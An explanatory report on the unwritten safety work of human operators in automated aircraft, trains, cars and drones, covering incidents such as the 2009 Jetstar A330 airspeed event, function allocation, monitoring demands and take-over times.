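# Assessing the implicit safety contributions of human operators in automated cyber-physical systems

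## What counts as an implicit safety contribution

A cyber-physical system uses computers to sense and control physical equipment, such as an aircraft, a train, a car or a chemical plant. Most of these systems still have an operator who runs or supervises them, on board or from a remote control room. Engineers have written down only part of what operators do to keep these systems safe. An implicit safety contribution is something an operator does that lowers risk but that no requirement, analysis or record states. Interest in the subject comes mainly from automation, which keeps changing the operator's job and sometimes removes it. Engineers can't check whether a new design preserves a contribution they don't know about.

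A flight over the Pacific illustrates most of the basic concepts. On 28 October 2009, a Jetstar Airbus A330 was cruising at 39,000 feet from Narita, Japan, to Coolangatta, Australia, with 203 passengers and 11 crew. *Unreliable airspeed indication 710 km south of Guam* (2011), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), reconstructs what happened. An A330 has three independent systems for measuring airspeed, each with its own pitot probe, a forward-facing tube that senses the pressure of the oncoming air. The flight guidance computers compare the three readings. If one differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and the autopilot stays on. If the remaining two then disagree, the autopilot and the autothrust, which sets engine power, both disconnect.

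Soon after the aircraft entered cloud, ice crystals probably blocked at least two of the probes. The captain's indicated speed fell from about 250 knots to about 50 and recovered within five seconds. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls reverted to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The pilots confirmed that the aircraft's attitude and thrust were normal, compared the three airspeed indicators, found that they agreed again, and re-engaged the autopilot 16 seconds after losing it. When it disconnected again 40 seconds later, they engaged the second autopilot instead and flew on to Coolangatta, and the aircraft stayed on its flight path throughout.

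The fault was the blocked probes, a part of the system that had stopped working. The hazard was the resulting situation, in which an airliner at cruising height had no reliable speed reading and no autopilot, and could stall or overspeed. Risk combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be, and *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) describes it roughly as the expected cost of hazardous outcomes. A fault can therefore be fairly common and still carry little risk if someone reliably deals with it.

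Certification is the step at which an authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, accepts evidence that a new aircraft type complies with the regulations. *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty* (McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, 2023) outlines the usual method. Engineers identify failure conditions (the effects that faults can have on the aircraft and the people in it), set safety requirements for those conditions, and then analyse whether the design meets the requirements. Airbus had classified disagreeing airspeeds on the A330 as a "major" failure condition, one that significantly reduces safety margins or leaves the crew less able to cope. Under the guidance of the time, a major condition could occur between once in 100,000 and once in ten million flight hours. Jetstar and its associated airline Qantas had seen two such events in more than 400,000 hours of A330 flying,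 which was within the limit.

The aircraft met its numerical target and the probes met their design specification, but the ATSB found that the specification did not cover some of the icing conditions an A330 can meet at high altitude. Having three probes did not help much, since the same cloud could ice all of them at once. The two pilots were part of the reason this gap in the engineering did not lead to a worse outcome.

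### Three degrees of explicitness

The airline's manual covered only some of what those pilots did. Its procedure for disagreeing airspeeds required them to compare the three indicators, and nothing more once the indicators agreed. The crew still watched the airspeeds closely for the rest of the flight and reviewed their situation to decide whether they needed other precautions. It therefore helps to separate an operator's duties by how explicit they are: specified and tested, assumed, or unwritten.

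Nuclear power has clear examples of operator duties that someone has specified and tested. In a serious leak, a reactor's emergency cooling system first draws water from a storage tank, then must switch to recirculating water before the tank runs dry. At one American reactor, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, approved a semiautomatic switchover in which valves move automatically and the operators carry out more than 10 manual actions. *Safety-related operator actions* describes work that Oak Ridge National Laboratory did for the NRC on how to set criteria for such duties. Researchers there combined training-simulator experiments, field data on similar events and task analysis into a model that predicts how long operators take to complete the correct actions. The model gives a probability distribution, which a designer can compare with the time available. NRC guidance also calls for a human-factors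 review when a plant owner modifies a control room in a way that could matter for safety and affects an action credited in the safety analysis (one that the analysts rely on to keep risk down).

In aviation, analysts assume that the crew will perform many duties. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) explains that the analysts who assess an aircraft's failure conditions must describe how they expect the crew to respond to each one. Manufacturers check some of these expectations, for instance by putting pilots in simulators, but they follow their own internal processes. The industry has no well-established common document on how to validate an expected response or how much evidence is enough.

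The Jetstar flight shows how wide the gap can get. A designer who lets an autopilot disconnect relies on the pilots to take over safely. But the ATSB found that most of the airline's A330 pilots had never received training in unreliable airspeed, and the captain that night could not recall any. Airbus had included the exercise in its recommended training since 2003. The contractor that trained most of these pilots on their previous aircraft, the A320, had left it out, and no Australian regulation specifically required it. The investigators rated this a minor safety issue because such events had been rare and mild with the make of probe fitted to the aircraft. That rating seems fair for this fleet, but the expected response had been in an analysis and a manual for years without anyone making sure that the pilots had practised it.

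The unwritten duties are harder to illustrate because they are not documented, and the best examples come from research that set out to find them. When Helsinki planned to make its metro driverless by 2014, a research team examined what the drivers contributed. *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011), which covers three linked studies, reports that besides the visible job of driving the train and working the doors, drivers anticipate, observe, interpret and react to events around the train. They are also an important link between the other people who keep the metro running. The team concluded that full automation could raise safety issues if its designers did not account for these roles. The evidence is qualitative and rather thin in places. A companion paper, *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* (2010), rests on 12 interviews and four field observations, and the metro organisation picked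 the participants. Studies like these can show that the hidden work exists, but not how many accidents it prevents.

One person can hold duties at the same moment that differ widely in how explicitly they are specified. Fisher and Chung (2025), in *The eyes and ears of the railway*, interviewed 46 people on Britain's railways, mostly about the work of train drivers. A driver must keep constant pressure on a foot pedal and press a button within seconds of hearing a buzzer, or the train may come to a halt. That duty is specified, and the equipment tests it throughout the day. The same drivers also feel the condition of the track through the moving train and use this to judge whether something is wrong, a skill the pedal does not measure.

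Strictly speaking, only unwritten contributions are implicit, but assumed duties also belong to the subject because much of the work needed to fulfil them is unwritten. For example, an analyst may write that the crew will regain control without mentioning that someone has to notice the problem, work out which instrument to doubt and decide how long to wait before acting.

### Four capacities

Contributions also differ in kind. Safety researcher Erik Hollnagel divides resilient performance, the ability to keep a system working through expected and unexpected conditions, into four capacities: to anticipate, monitor, respond and learn. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart et al., 2019), a NASA study, sorts airline pilots' accounts of routine flights by these capacities, and the everyday examples below draw on it.

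- To anticipate is to know what to expect. A pilot coming in to land prepares to break off the approach in case the aircraft ahead does not leave the runway in time.
- To monitor is to know what to look for. Pilots listen to other crews on the shared radio frequency, and may pick up from a voice that someone nearby is inexperienced or under stress.
- To respond is to know what to do. A pilot changes speed to fit in with a slower aircraft in front.
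- To learn is to know what has happened and to draw the right lesson from it. A crew that has hit a bird reports it over the radio, which costs the crew some effort and mostly helps whoever is flying behind.

The capacities overlap, and a single habit can serve more than one. A pilot who listens for stress in a voice is monitoring, but hearing it can also help the pilot anticipate a mistake. The scheme is useful because it directs attention away from emergencies. Someone who looks for operators' contributions only in how they handle faults will find little besides responses.

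On the Jetstar flight, for example, the pilots had been steering around cloud build-ups for several minutes, and they switched on the seat belt sign before entering the cloud, although they expected no turbulence. Learning was the weak point, more for organisations than for pilots. The same aircraft had had a very similar event in March 2009. That crew described it in the technical log, but nobody investigated until the October event, when some of the data was gone. British train drivers partly address this problem by telling other drivers, including those at other companies, about near misses. One driver told Fisher and Chung that they were "not so keen" on sharing their mistakes with management. The lessons drivers share this way make the railway safer but don't appear in its records.

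### Why the distinction matters to a designer

A designer who replaces a person can reproduce only the duties that someone has listed. According to McCormick and colleagues, once automation becomes responsible for a critical decision, it must make every contribution to safety that a human pilot made in the same role, including handling situations that nobody foresaw. A replacement for the Jetstar crew built from the documents alone would compare the three airspeeds, as the manual requires, and would have the tables of pitch and thrust settings for flying without a speed reading. But its designer would have no particular reason to make it monitor the airspeed more closely for the remaining hours of the flight, since the procedure had already ended.

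A further difficulty is that the human is often the safety measure. Alves and colleagues point out that current assurance methods for aircraft rely on automation handing authority to a pilot when something goes wrong. Removing the pilot, or reducing the crew from two to one, creates requirements that the old design never had to meet. Neogi and colleagues conclude that researchers must be able to characterise the human contribution before anyone changes the roles, since otherwise they cannot predict how the change will affect the safety of the whole system.

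An implicit safety contribution can disappear even when the operator stays. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) includes a Swedish desk analysis of the move from manual driving to automatic driving with a driver still in the cab. The analysis found that drivers shift toward supervisory monitoring and are more exposed to boredom, fatigue and loss of skill, which may make them less able to do the unwritten part of the job.

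A designer does not have to copy everything a person does. Some duties disappear when the hazard does. If doors along the platform edge keep people off the track, nobody needs to watch for them falling onto it. People also cause accidents. Holbrook and colleagues note that accident analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, a figure that advocates of fuller automation use. A replacement could lose several human contributions and still be safer overall. But to show that, its designers would need to know which contributions were being lost, and the 80% figure covers only the errors. In Helsinki, a decision on full metro automation must come later, according to Kaupunkiliikenne's *Improving metro capacity and reliability*, and would most likely mean further investment in the core tunnels and in every underground station.

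### Contributions, intentions and outcomes

An action does not count as a safety contribution just because the operator meant well or nobody was hurt. Holbrook and colleagues criticise existing classification schemes for conflating good behaviour with good results. Their example is the rejected takeoff, which some schemes list as a positive action, although whether it is safer to stop or continue depends on the situation in which the pilot has to decide.

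In June 2019, a Boeing 747 flying from London to Phoenix gave unreliable airspeed indications at the top of its climb, with overspeed warnings and a stall warning. The AAIB, the British air accident investigator, found that while recovering the aircraft, the crew carried out the unreliable airspeed procedure, which was correct, and also the stall warning procedure, which the situation did not require. The stall warning procedure does not count as a contribution, even though the crew surely meant well and recovered the aircraft.

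An action can be sound even if an accident follows. Fisher and Chung cite a study by Noort and colleagues of cockpit voice recordings from 172 aviation accidents. Crew members had voiced safety concerns in all but two of them. Speaking up was right, and what happened next depended on how the others responded. An analyst who judged behaviour by its results would count all those warnings as failures.

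Luck also affects the outcome. The Jetstar crew followed the procedure, but their airspeed problem was shorter than most recorded cases, and the ATSB thought a much longer one could have been a more serious challenge. Air France flight 447, also an A330, transmitted several of the same fault messages before it crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. The safe landing at Coolangatta is weak evidence of how well the Jetstar crew would have coped with a harder version of the same fault.

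A better test relies on what the operator could have known at the time. An action is a contribution if it generally reduces the chance or severity of harm in situations that look the same to the operator, whatever the outcome in the particular case. Doing nothing can count. When the captain's display dropped to 50 knots, acting on the false reading would have been dangerous, and the crew did not do so. Preparation can also count when it goes unused, because a pilot who is ready to break off a landing makes that landing safer even if the runway turns out to be clear.

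## How responsibilities are divided between people and automation

An operator's written duties come mostly from function allocation, the decision about which tasks go to people and which to automation. Designers have based that decision on what people and machines each do well, on a chosen level of automation, or on how the tasks depend on one another. All of these approaches can leave the operator with work that isn't on any task list.

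### Comparing people with machines

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues listed what people and machines each do better, in a report on air traffic control for the US National Research Council. They rated people higher at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from examples to general rules, and using judgement. They rated machines higher at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer can use the list to assign each task in a new system to whichever of the two does it better.

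Such lists are easy to use, but Neogi and colleagues object that they treat human abilities as the same in every design and offer no theory of why people do a task well or badly. The lists also divide tasks between human and machine without considering how the two will work together. A designer who gives the machine everything it does well may leave the person without the awareness needed to do the rest.

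According to Neogi and colleagues, the Fitts report called people poor passive monitors, though it is often cited for the broader claim that humans are bad at monitoring. A pilot flying by hand checks the airspeed constantly because the next movement of the controls depends on it, but a pilot watching an autopilot has little use for the same reading unless something is wrong. If the passive role causes much of the trouble, designers can change that role instead of having to automate the monitoring or accept the misses. Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Pennsylvania State University, cited the same report when she told a 2026 conference that "human operators are poor monitors", according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026). Her example, however, was of passive monitoring, having to "just sit and stare"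 at a machine.

In practice, designers may divide tasks by cost rather than by whether people or machines do them better. In *Three laws good*, Cook, Simpson and colleagues consider software that steers a vehicle with several control surfaces, such as rudders or fins. Each surface can work or fail, so four surfaces give 16 combinations and eight give 256. Engineers would have to show that the software copes with all of them. It is cheaper to automate the case where everything works and leave the rest to the operator, which Cook and colleagues call "residualisation". Designers often justify this by saying that operators used to steer the vehicle anyway. But the old system probably had more operators, and they steered regularly. The remaining operators get less practice and have to handle the failures that were too complicated to automate.

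### Levels of automation

Another approach is to choose how much of a task the machine will do. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the version most people now use, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts without seeking approval, and the levels differ mainly in whether it informs the person afterwards, until at level 10 it ignores the person.

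The car industry uses six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, a standards body. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. Automation controls either steering or speed at level 1 and both at level 2, while the driver keeps watching the road. At level 3 the system does all the driving under stated conditions, but the driver must take over when the system signals. A level 4 system doesn't need the driver as a backup under its stated conditions, and a level 5 system can drive anywhere a person could.

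Railways have four grades of automation (GoA):

- GoA1: a driver controls the train, and a protection system can stop it if the driver goes too fast or passes a signal.
- GoA2: automation moves and stops the train between stations. The driver stays in the cab to watch the track and take over if needed, and often works the doors.
- GoA3: nobody drives from the cab, but an attendant on board can help with doors and emergencies.
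- GoA4: the train runs without staff on board.

These scales make it easy to compare systems, but they leave out much of what determines whether the person can do the remaining job. A designer can't tell from "level 3" what the driver will be able to see when the request to take over comes, or how recently the driver will have practised. SAE presents its levels as technical descriptions, so they don't determine who is legally responsible for a crash. The railway grades cover functions such as driving and working the doors, but not the unwritten work that researchers found metro drivers in Helsinki were doing.

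Each increase in automation can make the person's remaining work harder. Pritchett told the Volpe Center, a US transport research centre, that human tasks are becoming rarer and more difficult. Supervising an autopilot is manageable for someone who is used to flying by hand, but as automation takes over more of the flying, supervisors get less of that practice and must still recognise when to step in.

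A single level of automation poorly describes a system whose division of work changes during operation. Neogi and colleagues describe an MIT study of 101 interactions between controllers, human or machine, in aerospace systems. Some designs let controllers share authority, pass it to one another or change who was in charge. Systems not yet in service tended to have more of these features than those already in use. The sample may not be representative, because the researchers found most of their examples while reading papers about teaming. Still, it suggests that fixed levels will describe future aircraft less well than current ones.

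### Allocating by dependence

A designer can instead start from how the tasks depend on each other. Neogi and colleagues recommend assigning tasks to machines in ways that preserve or improve people's ability to handle surprises. This can contradict a Fitts-style list. A machine may hold a course more steadily than a pilot, but the pilot may need to fly regularly to take over well. Pritchett suggests automating routine radio calls and broad system checks while pilots keep more of the flying.

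Bhattacharyya (2016), in *Analysis and Synthesis of Allocations of Authority and Responsibility*, turns part of this approach into a calculation. The actions involved in bringing aircraft in to land are points in a network, and weighted links join actions that exchange information. An optimisation then divides the actions between the aircraft and the ground to minimise the information passed between them, within limits on each side's workload. Without these limits, the calculation could favour giving all the work to one side, because an agent that does everything needs no information from anyone else.

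The weakness is that a model contains only the dependencies someone put into it. If it has no entry for the feel of the track, for example, the model will show no loss when a train driver is moved to a control room.

### How a monitoring task appears

In *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015) define authority as the requirement to carry out a task and responsibility as accountability for its outcome. An authority-responsibility mismatch occurs when one agent has the authority and another has the responsibility. They credit the idea to David Woods, who described it in 1985.

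Neogi and colleagues give an example from electric aircraft that take off vertically. These can be hard to control when they slow down and shift from flying on their wings to hovering on their rotors, so designers have proposed an automated hover mode. The mismatch then develops in steps:

1. The designer gives the hovering to automation, and the pilot's task list gets shorter.
2. The pilot remains answerable for the flight.
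3. To answer for the hover, the pilot needs to know whether the mode has engaged and whether it is working.
4. The pilot therefore has to check the displays often enough to notice a problem in time, and be ready to step in.

The last two steps are work, but a list of who does what will not include them. The amount of work also depends on details of the design. For example, if the mode engages by itself below a certain speed, the pilot has to watch for it.

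A designer can find such tasks by adding a column for responsibility to the allocation table and comparing it with the column for authority. Wherever the two differ, the responsible agent has something to monitor. Ijtsma and colleagues did this for aircraft arriving at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, with eight groups of functions that either the flight crew or the air traffic controller could perform. They combined five allocations of authority with five of responsibility. Five of the groups look like this in one of the 25 combinations:

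| Function | Who does it | Who is answerable | Monitoring task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the descent | Flight crew | Flight crew | None |
| Steering | Flight crew | Flight crew | None |
| Controlling speed | Flight crew | Controller | Controller monitors speed |
| Managing the route | Flight crew | Controller | Controller monitors the route |
| Handling abnormal situations | Controller | Controller | None |

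The first two columns show only one of the controller's three jobs here. The same comparison works when the second column contains an autopilot instead of a crew. All 25 combinations create monitoring except the five in which authority and responsibility match exactly.

The researchers then simulated three aircraft arriving in two streams that merged before landing. Their model crews and controller acted instantly and made no mistakes, so any excessive demand had to come from the allocation. The total demand on each agent depended more on responsibility than on authority, so giving a task away brings limited relief to someone who is still responsible for it. Timing also mattered. In one combination, the controller had heavy monitoring to do starting 100, 180 and 480 seconds into the simulation, and an average would hide these peaks.

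Agents needed the most information for their own tasks when the crew and the controller shared the work about equally, because they had to coordinate more. They needed more information for monitoring as the number of mismatches rose.

These figures count actions and exchanges of information. Nobody measured how hard real controllers would find the work. The model also assumed that the responsible agent checks every action the moment it happens. Real controllers would probably check less often, which would reduce their workload but also let them miss things.

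A mismatch can be useful because a second agent then monitors the task. Bhattacharyya notes that designers may create one on purpose for this reason, but that the monitoring is demanding. It must continue at some level all the time, because nobody knows when the other agent will fail. The person monitoring also needs the same information as the agent doing the task, or something equivalent, and the decision to intervene can be difficult and urgent. It makes sense to list the monitoring as a task early and check that someone can do it. Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2016), in *Modeling the monitoring inherent within aviation function allocations*, showed that a simulation can detect these monitoring tasks automatically, which lets designers compare many allocations before they build anything.

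### A degraded battery among 60 drone flights

Listing a monitoring task doesn't guarantee that the monitoring will work. Neogi and colleagues summarise a study in which Pritchett's group at Penn State examined this by simulating a cookie-delivery service. Over one simulated day, five small electric drones completed 30 missions, totalling 60 flights, beyond the remote operator's sight. Several agents shared the work of running the service. The researchers gave one drone a degraded battery, so if no one noticed, it would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight.

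The simulation used the same software as the Schiphol study and again created monitoring tasks wherever authority and responsibility differed. The group compared the rates of true positives (correctly detecting the degraded battery) and false positives (raising an alarm without good reason) that could be achieved with what it called basic, full and extended monitoring. None of the three detected perfectly. Neogi and colleagues don't report the rates or define the three forms, so their account doesn't show how far short each one fell or whether one was clearly better.

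Monitoring gave the agents more to do and more information to pass to one another. The accuracy of monitoring varied significantly with who held which information and when the check took place. For instance, a check after takeoff is too late to keep a drone on the ground.

Workload made the timing of monitoring worse, because busy agents put it off, sometimes until it could no longer help. A missed check usually goes unnoticed because nothing was wrong, while delaying a delivery has immediate consequences. Airlines deal with this through crew resource management, a set of practices for working together in the cockpit. It explicitly requires monitoring that pilots might otherwise skip under time pressure. Neogi and colleagues suggest that new kinds of operation may need something similar.

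Accuracy also depended on what counted as a correct detection. The researchers could compare an alert with an idealised model of the process or with the practical goal of the operation. If a battery held less charge than the model predicted but still enough for a short flight, an alert would be correct according to the model but a false alarm according to the goal, so no monitor could meet both standards.

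Even an attentive supervisor could face any of these obstacles, and could miss the battery fault if someone else had the relevant reading. A simulation of one fault in one imaginary business can't show how often real operators would miss it, but it is a good reason to distrust a safety analysis that assumes monitoring always succeeds.

The problem could grow as companies ask each operator to look after more drones, because each additional drone can add more to check. Neogi and colleagues warn that too little information and activity can leave operators slow to respond, while too much can overload them. So far, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used case-by-case waivers to approve operations in which people share responsibility for several small drones.

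### Should a person keep final responsibility?

Under section 91.3 of the US Federal Aviation Administration's regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. This applies to remote pilots too, however much automation they use. "Final authority" here means the power to overrule, which a pilot keeps even while the autopilot is flying. As Pritchett explained in her 2026 talk, a pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but can't delegate responsibility for a safe outcome.

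The best argument for this arrangement is that designers can't foresee everything. In 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 lost the hydraulic systems that moved its control surfaces. The crew steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, where the aircraft crashed on landing but most of the people on board survived. Cook and colleagues cite this flight as an example of a failure that the aircraft's systems were not set up to handle. They add that even if automation could improvise like this, its ability to do so would be difficult to verify. An operator with the power and duty to overrule the automation is a safeguard against situations that nobody tested.

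A clear rule about who has final authority also helps engineers. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), a team led by Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, worked out the duties of a pilot and an automated copilot for urban flights. They started from the rule that the human always has final authority, and formal verification and simulation helped them find several errors in their design. They didn't address what happens when a busy human doesn't respond to an alert, which they left for future work.

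Neogi and colleagues write that a pilot may lack the time, the awareness of the situation, or the up-to-date skills to deal with a fault. Sometimes there may be nothing useful to do. For example, they say it is unclear how a pilot could recover an eight-rotor aircraft whose flight control system fails catastrophically. Making the pilot answerable for such a failure doesn't make anyone safer, and it can hide the need for a better design. Cook and colleagues warn that the operator can become a scapegoat for poor design.

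Pritchett proposes keeping people responsible but reducing how much they have to watch. According to Aerospace America, she compares good automation to a capable subordinate who can take on a job without constant supervision. Such a system would explain what it was doing, detect when it was reaching its limits and ask for help. Most current automation can't do this, so the supervisor has to spot the problem unaided. Her proposal would make the supervisor's job more realistic, but the supervisor would then depend on the automation to detect its own limits, and engineers would have to test that ability like any other safety function.

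Both sides have a point because assigning responsibility has two purposes. It settles who answers for an accident, and it is meant to give someone a reason to prevent one. A regulator can achieve the first by writing a rule, but the second works only if the person has the information, time and skill to act. Designers can check this for every monitoring task in the allocation table. There is a good case for keeping the person responsible for tasks where they could realistically step in. For the rest, the design has to provide the protection, and it would be fairer for the manufacturer or the operating company to answer for accidents. Cook and colleagues suggest that applying liability more aggressively to claims about automation could strengthen the case for designing operator and system to work together.

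## How operators detect faults and recover, and where they fail

To recover from a fault or a worsening situation, the operator has to notice it, diagnose it well enough to know what would help, choose a response and carry it out to bring the system back to a safe state. Whether a person can realistically do this depends largely on how much time they have.

These stages can overlap. A pilot who doesn't yet know which instrument is wrong can set a pitch and thrust that will keep the aircraft flying, and work out the rest afterwards. The diagnosis doesn't have to be complete either, since a crew can shut down a burning engine without knowing what set it alight. But each stage takes time, and when one follows another, a recovery has to meet this condition:

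time to notice + time to diagnose + time to choose + time to act < time available

The time available to an operator runs from the start of the fault to the last moment when action could still prevent harm. That moment comes before the harm because brakes, valves and engines take time to respond. Acting within this time doesn't guarantee a recovery, since the operator can still do the wrong thing. Human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how often people fail at a task, accounts for variation in both the time available and the time operators need.

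Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) under the driver's supervision, and its sensors miss a lorry standing 180 metres ahead. Hard braking slows the car by 6 metres per second every second, so it needs 75 metres to stop. That leaves 105 metres, or 3.5 seconds, before the brakes must come on. Assume that after noticing the lorry, the driver takes half a second to realise that the car isn't slowing, half a second to decide to brake and half a second to press the pedal.

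| | Driver notices after 1 second | Driver notices after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes come on after | 2.5 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Distance left at that point | 105 metres | 45 metres |
| Distance needed to stop | 75 metres | 75 metres |
| Result | Stops 30 metres short | Hits the lorry at about 68 km/h |

The two drivers are equally quick once they have seen the lorry. Even if the slower driver halved the time for the other three stages, the total of 3.75 seconds would still be too long.

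Real drivers' take-over times vary widely. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, pooled 129 studies and found that drivers needed 2.7 seconds on average to take over, which would be fast enough here. But the averages for individual test conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds, although the slowest probably came from situations with no urgency.

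### What airline crews achieve

Some of the best evidence on recovery comes from airlines, which send trained observers to sit in on ordinary flights. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a working group from the US regulator, manufacturers, airlines and pilots, draws on 9,155 such flights worldwide. On 20% of the flights, observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat, meaning something the crew had to manage. Most equipment malfunctions don't lead to an incident or accident, so dealing with faults is fairly routine work for airline pilots.

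The group also reviewed 26 accidents and 20 "major incidents", events that fell short of an accident but that official boards had investigated. Malfunctions were a factor in four of the accidents (15%) and a threat in "over 50%" of the major incidents. Neogi and colleagues give the second figure as 55%, which would be 11 of the 20. They add that the crew had no checklist or defined procedure for the malfunction in over 45% of "those cases".

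It isn't entirely clear what that 45% is a share of. Literally, it means five of the 11 malfunction incidents, but the group's charts generally show each problem as a share of all the events in a set, which would make it at least nine of the 20. Either way, at least five crews had to work out a response to a serious fault that had no written procedure.

Comparing the 55% with the 15% doesn't show that crews nearly always recover. Boards often investigated these incidents because something unusual had failed, which partly explains the high share. The group reviewed only events that involved managing the aircraft's flight path, and it warns that its percentages don't show how often such events happen. The 20% is a better guide to how often pilots have to deal with malfunctions, although it doesn't measure how difficult the faults were.

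Observers also recorded how well crews caught errors in using the automation, such as a wrong entry in the flight computer. Crews detected and corrected 52% of these errors before they had further effects, while 37% led to another error or put the aircraft in an undesired state. The remaining 11% apparently did no harm even though nobody corrected them, so a crew that makes many such errors may be relying partly on luck.

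Choosing and acting can be difficult even when the problem is obvious. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable on its approach, airlines generally want the crew to abandon the landing and go around. Crews did this in only 3% of the unstable approaches that observers saw. Another 87% ended in landings within all limits, and 10% in safe landings that exceeded a limit, for example by touching down slightly long. Of the crews who went around, 98% exceeded some limit in the process, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Pilots rarely get to practise this demanding manoeuvre in service, so they may have some reason to avoid it, but continuing an unstable approach is also risky.

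### Accidents that could have been worse

In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a study for the US transport department, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) selected 14 airline accidents from 1988 to 2018 that ended better than anyone might have expected. They classified the pilots' actions using the engineer Jens Rasmussen's three levels of performance. Skill-based performance is so well practised that it needs little thought. Rule-based performance applies a known procedure, while knowledge-based performance works out an answer to a new problem and demands the most thought. They left out routine flying and cases where crews simply followed checklists, and listed how crews had adapted rules or found new solutions.

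In May 1988, a TACA Boeing 737 flew into heavy rain and hail while descending to New Orleans, and both engines stopped. The crew had no checklist for losing two engines, so they applied the checklist for losing one to each engine. The engines did not return to useful power, and the captain shut them down before they overheated. Air traffic control suggested nearby lakes, an airport and a highway, but the crew rejected these and headed for a canal. They kept looking for a better place to land while they could still change course, and at about 1,500 feet the first officer noticed a strip of grass on a levee beside the canal, which looked safer. The captain flew the airliner partly sideways to lose speed and line up with the grass, and all 45 passengers survived.

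A Scandinavian Airlines flight in December 1991 shows both a failed diagnosis and a successful recovery. Ice from the wings entered the engines on takeoff. About 25 seconds into the flight, the right engine began to surge, meaning that the airflow through it was breaking down. Vibration made the instruments hard to read. The pilots throttled back, but this didn't help, and an automatic system the airline did not know about was increasing the thrust. The right engine failed 51 seconds after the first sign of trouble. The left one began to surge 14 seconds later, and the pilots didn't notice until it had failed too. The investigators found that the airline had not trained the pilots to identify and correct surges.

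The crew did much better after that. The first officer pulled the fire handle as soon as the alarm sounded, although the procedure was to wait ten seconds. The airline's checklist gave no speeds or flap settings for an approach without engines. An off-duty captain who had come forward to help had once written his own checklist for this, and he used it to extend the flaps gradually. The captain picked a field and deliberately flew through the treetops to slow the descent. The aircraft broke into three pieces, but everyone survived. The off-duty captain's checklist helped, but a designer studying the airline's manuals would not have found it.

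The study can't show how often crews succeed, because it covers only accidents in which they did. The researchers also left crew errors out of the analysis. When part of an Aloha Airlines 737's roof tore off at 24,000 feet, for example, the captain found that the aircraft became harder to control below 170 knots and chose the landing speed accordingly. But US accident investigators found that the crew had descended faster than the checklist for a damaged structure advised. Any estimate of the crew's net effect on safety would need to include both actions.

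Some of the improvisation also drew on earlier practice. On United Airlines flight 232, whose crew steered with engine power after losing all hydraulics, a flight instructor travelling as a passenger worked the throttles. He had read about an earlier crash with the same kind of failure, wondered whether throttles alone could control an aircraft, and practised it in a simulator. This suggests that training could prepare pilots for some faults considered unforeseeable.

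*Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) reviewed 20 pilot reports of malfunctions and five accidents, including the two 737 MAX crashes. Pilots had trouble recognising, diagnosing and managing faults, and deciding when to stop troubleshooting and start planning to land elsewhere. Diagnosis has no natural end, and time spent on it leaves less for the other stages. In the accidents, experienced crews made well-timed decisions, while time pressure and a heavy workload before the malfunction seemed to make the response worse. The researchers call these observations somewhat speculative, which seems right because they come from only five accidents, chosen by the study's sponsors.

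### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explains why automation can make recovery harder. Designers who distrust operators still leave them the tasks that remain after automation, which are to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires the manual skill to stabilise the process and the knowledge to diagnose it.

Both abilities depend on regular use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated process may lose the skill to control it, and may make it oscillate instead of stabilizing it. Yet operators usually take over when something is wrong with the process, so they may need more skill than normal operation required.

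Later experiments have studied several of the problems that Bainbridge brought together separately. Norman Mackworth had already measured the decline of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, in an experiment he reported in 1948. People watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and looked for occasional double-length steps. They missed roughly 15% of them in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. Most of the decline came early, so a short shift doesn't necessarily prevent it. A blank clock is duller than a cockpit or a control room, but Mackworth's signals were also far more frequent than most serious faults.

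Complacency is checking automation less than its reliability justifies. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while automation monitored a set of engine gauges and sometimes failed. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people detected about 33% of its failures. When it alternated between high and low, they detected about 82%. In a second experiment, where people only had to monitor, they detected nearly all the failures. The volunteers could clearly read the gauges, but they mostly stopped looking at them when they had other work and the automation behaved consistently.

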